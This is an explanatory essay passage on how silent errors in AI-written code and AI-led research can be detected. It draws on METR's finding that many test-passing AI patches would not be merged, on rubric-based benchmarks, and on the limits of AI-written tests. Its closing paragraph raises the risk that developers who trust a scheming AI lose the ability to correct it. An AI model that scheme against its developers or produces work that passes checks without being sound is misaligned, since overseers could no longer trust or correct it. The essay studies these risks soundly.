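Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Google's AI and Anthropic's found the EDK II flaw independently, as The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports. If one AI system finds 40 flaws in the hospital's software, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the second has found half of the flaws that the first found. If the searches are independent, the second has probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 60 in total. Together the two have found 50, leaving about 10. Biologists estimate fish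 populations in a similar way. But if the systems tend to miss the same flaws, their findings will overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate will be too low.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests are the easiest way to notice a fault in code, and *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluator METR, gives some idea of how much they miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change. Of the changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

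The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. METR adjusted this figure for variation in maintainers' decisions. It had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for a model's changes by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

Some rejections were about quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were about faults, where the change had passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. In these cases people noticed the failure by, in effect, judging the work.

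The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. Failing the tests was therefore a reliable sign that something was wrong, while passing them was only weak evidence that the code was sound. The failure rate for current models may be lower, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, with no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

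One response is to write down the maintainers' judgement in advance. The AI company Cognition did this for a benchmark of 150 tasks. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers took part and that each task took 40 hours of work. A solution passes only if it has no fault that would lead a maintainer to reject it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria include whether a change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. Others can then apply the criteria to any number of models without asking the maintainers again. But at 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, and the hospital would have to pay for new criteria for each new part of its software.

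Having the AI write the tests would be much cheaper, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the tests then stop being independent evidence. If the hospital's AI takes the dose on a prescription to be per day when the doctor meant the dose each time, it will make the same mistake in the module and in the test, and the module will pass. Someone then has to check whether the tests match what the hospital wanted, as well as checking the code. Human review can miss errors too. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful got past several human and automated reviews as well as its tests.

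### People make silent errors too

Human scientists, managers and programmers have always made errors that nobody noticed for years, and science, business and software have improved anyway. An AI that makes such errors would still be useful if it made no more of them than the people it replaces, or if its errors did no more damage.

Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 persuaded them to abandon the idea, and physics went on to quantum mechanics. Later work corrected the error even though the experts' judgement had been poor. Such correction has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where ideas are harder to test conclusively.

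In business, competition can remove a bad strategy even if nobody works out what was wrong with it, because the company that follows it shrinks. This works only if companies try different things. If they all took advice from the same AI, there would be fewer differences for competition to act on.

Hidden software flaws have done less damage than they could have, partly because attackers also had trouble finding and using them. Researchers quoted by Sabin said the PHP flaws took an exceptionally complicated series of steps to exploit. A security executive told Sabin that defenders had always relied on the delay between a flaw appearing and someone building a working attack, and that this delay is rapidly shrinking. The AI systems that help maintainers find old flaws can also help attackers, so leaving a security hole open for four years is more dangerous than it used to be.

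For most code and strategy, the comparison with human work is therefore a fair answer, provided people keep the safeguards that made human errors survivable. A hospital can run the AI's software alongside the old system for a while and use a different company's model to check the new code. Boards can take advice from more than one source. These measures cost money, but they don't require anyone to judge the work perfectly.

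The answer is much weaker for an assessment that a powerful AI is safe. Physicists lost some decades to the aether but could still correct their mistake, while developers who wrongly trusted a scheming AI might lose the ability to correct theirs. Doing the research without AI wouldn't remove the problem, because people can also write overconfident safety assessments. Carlsmith also fears that human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up if AI starts to improve itself. He thinks developers may need to hold back AI's capabilities to give alignment research enough time, whether people or AI systems do it.
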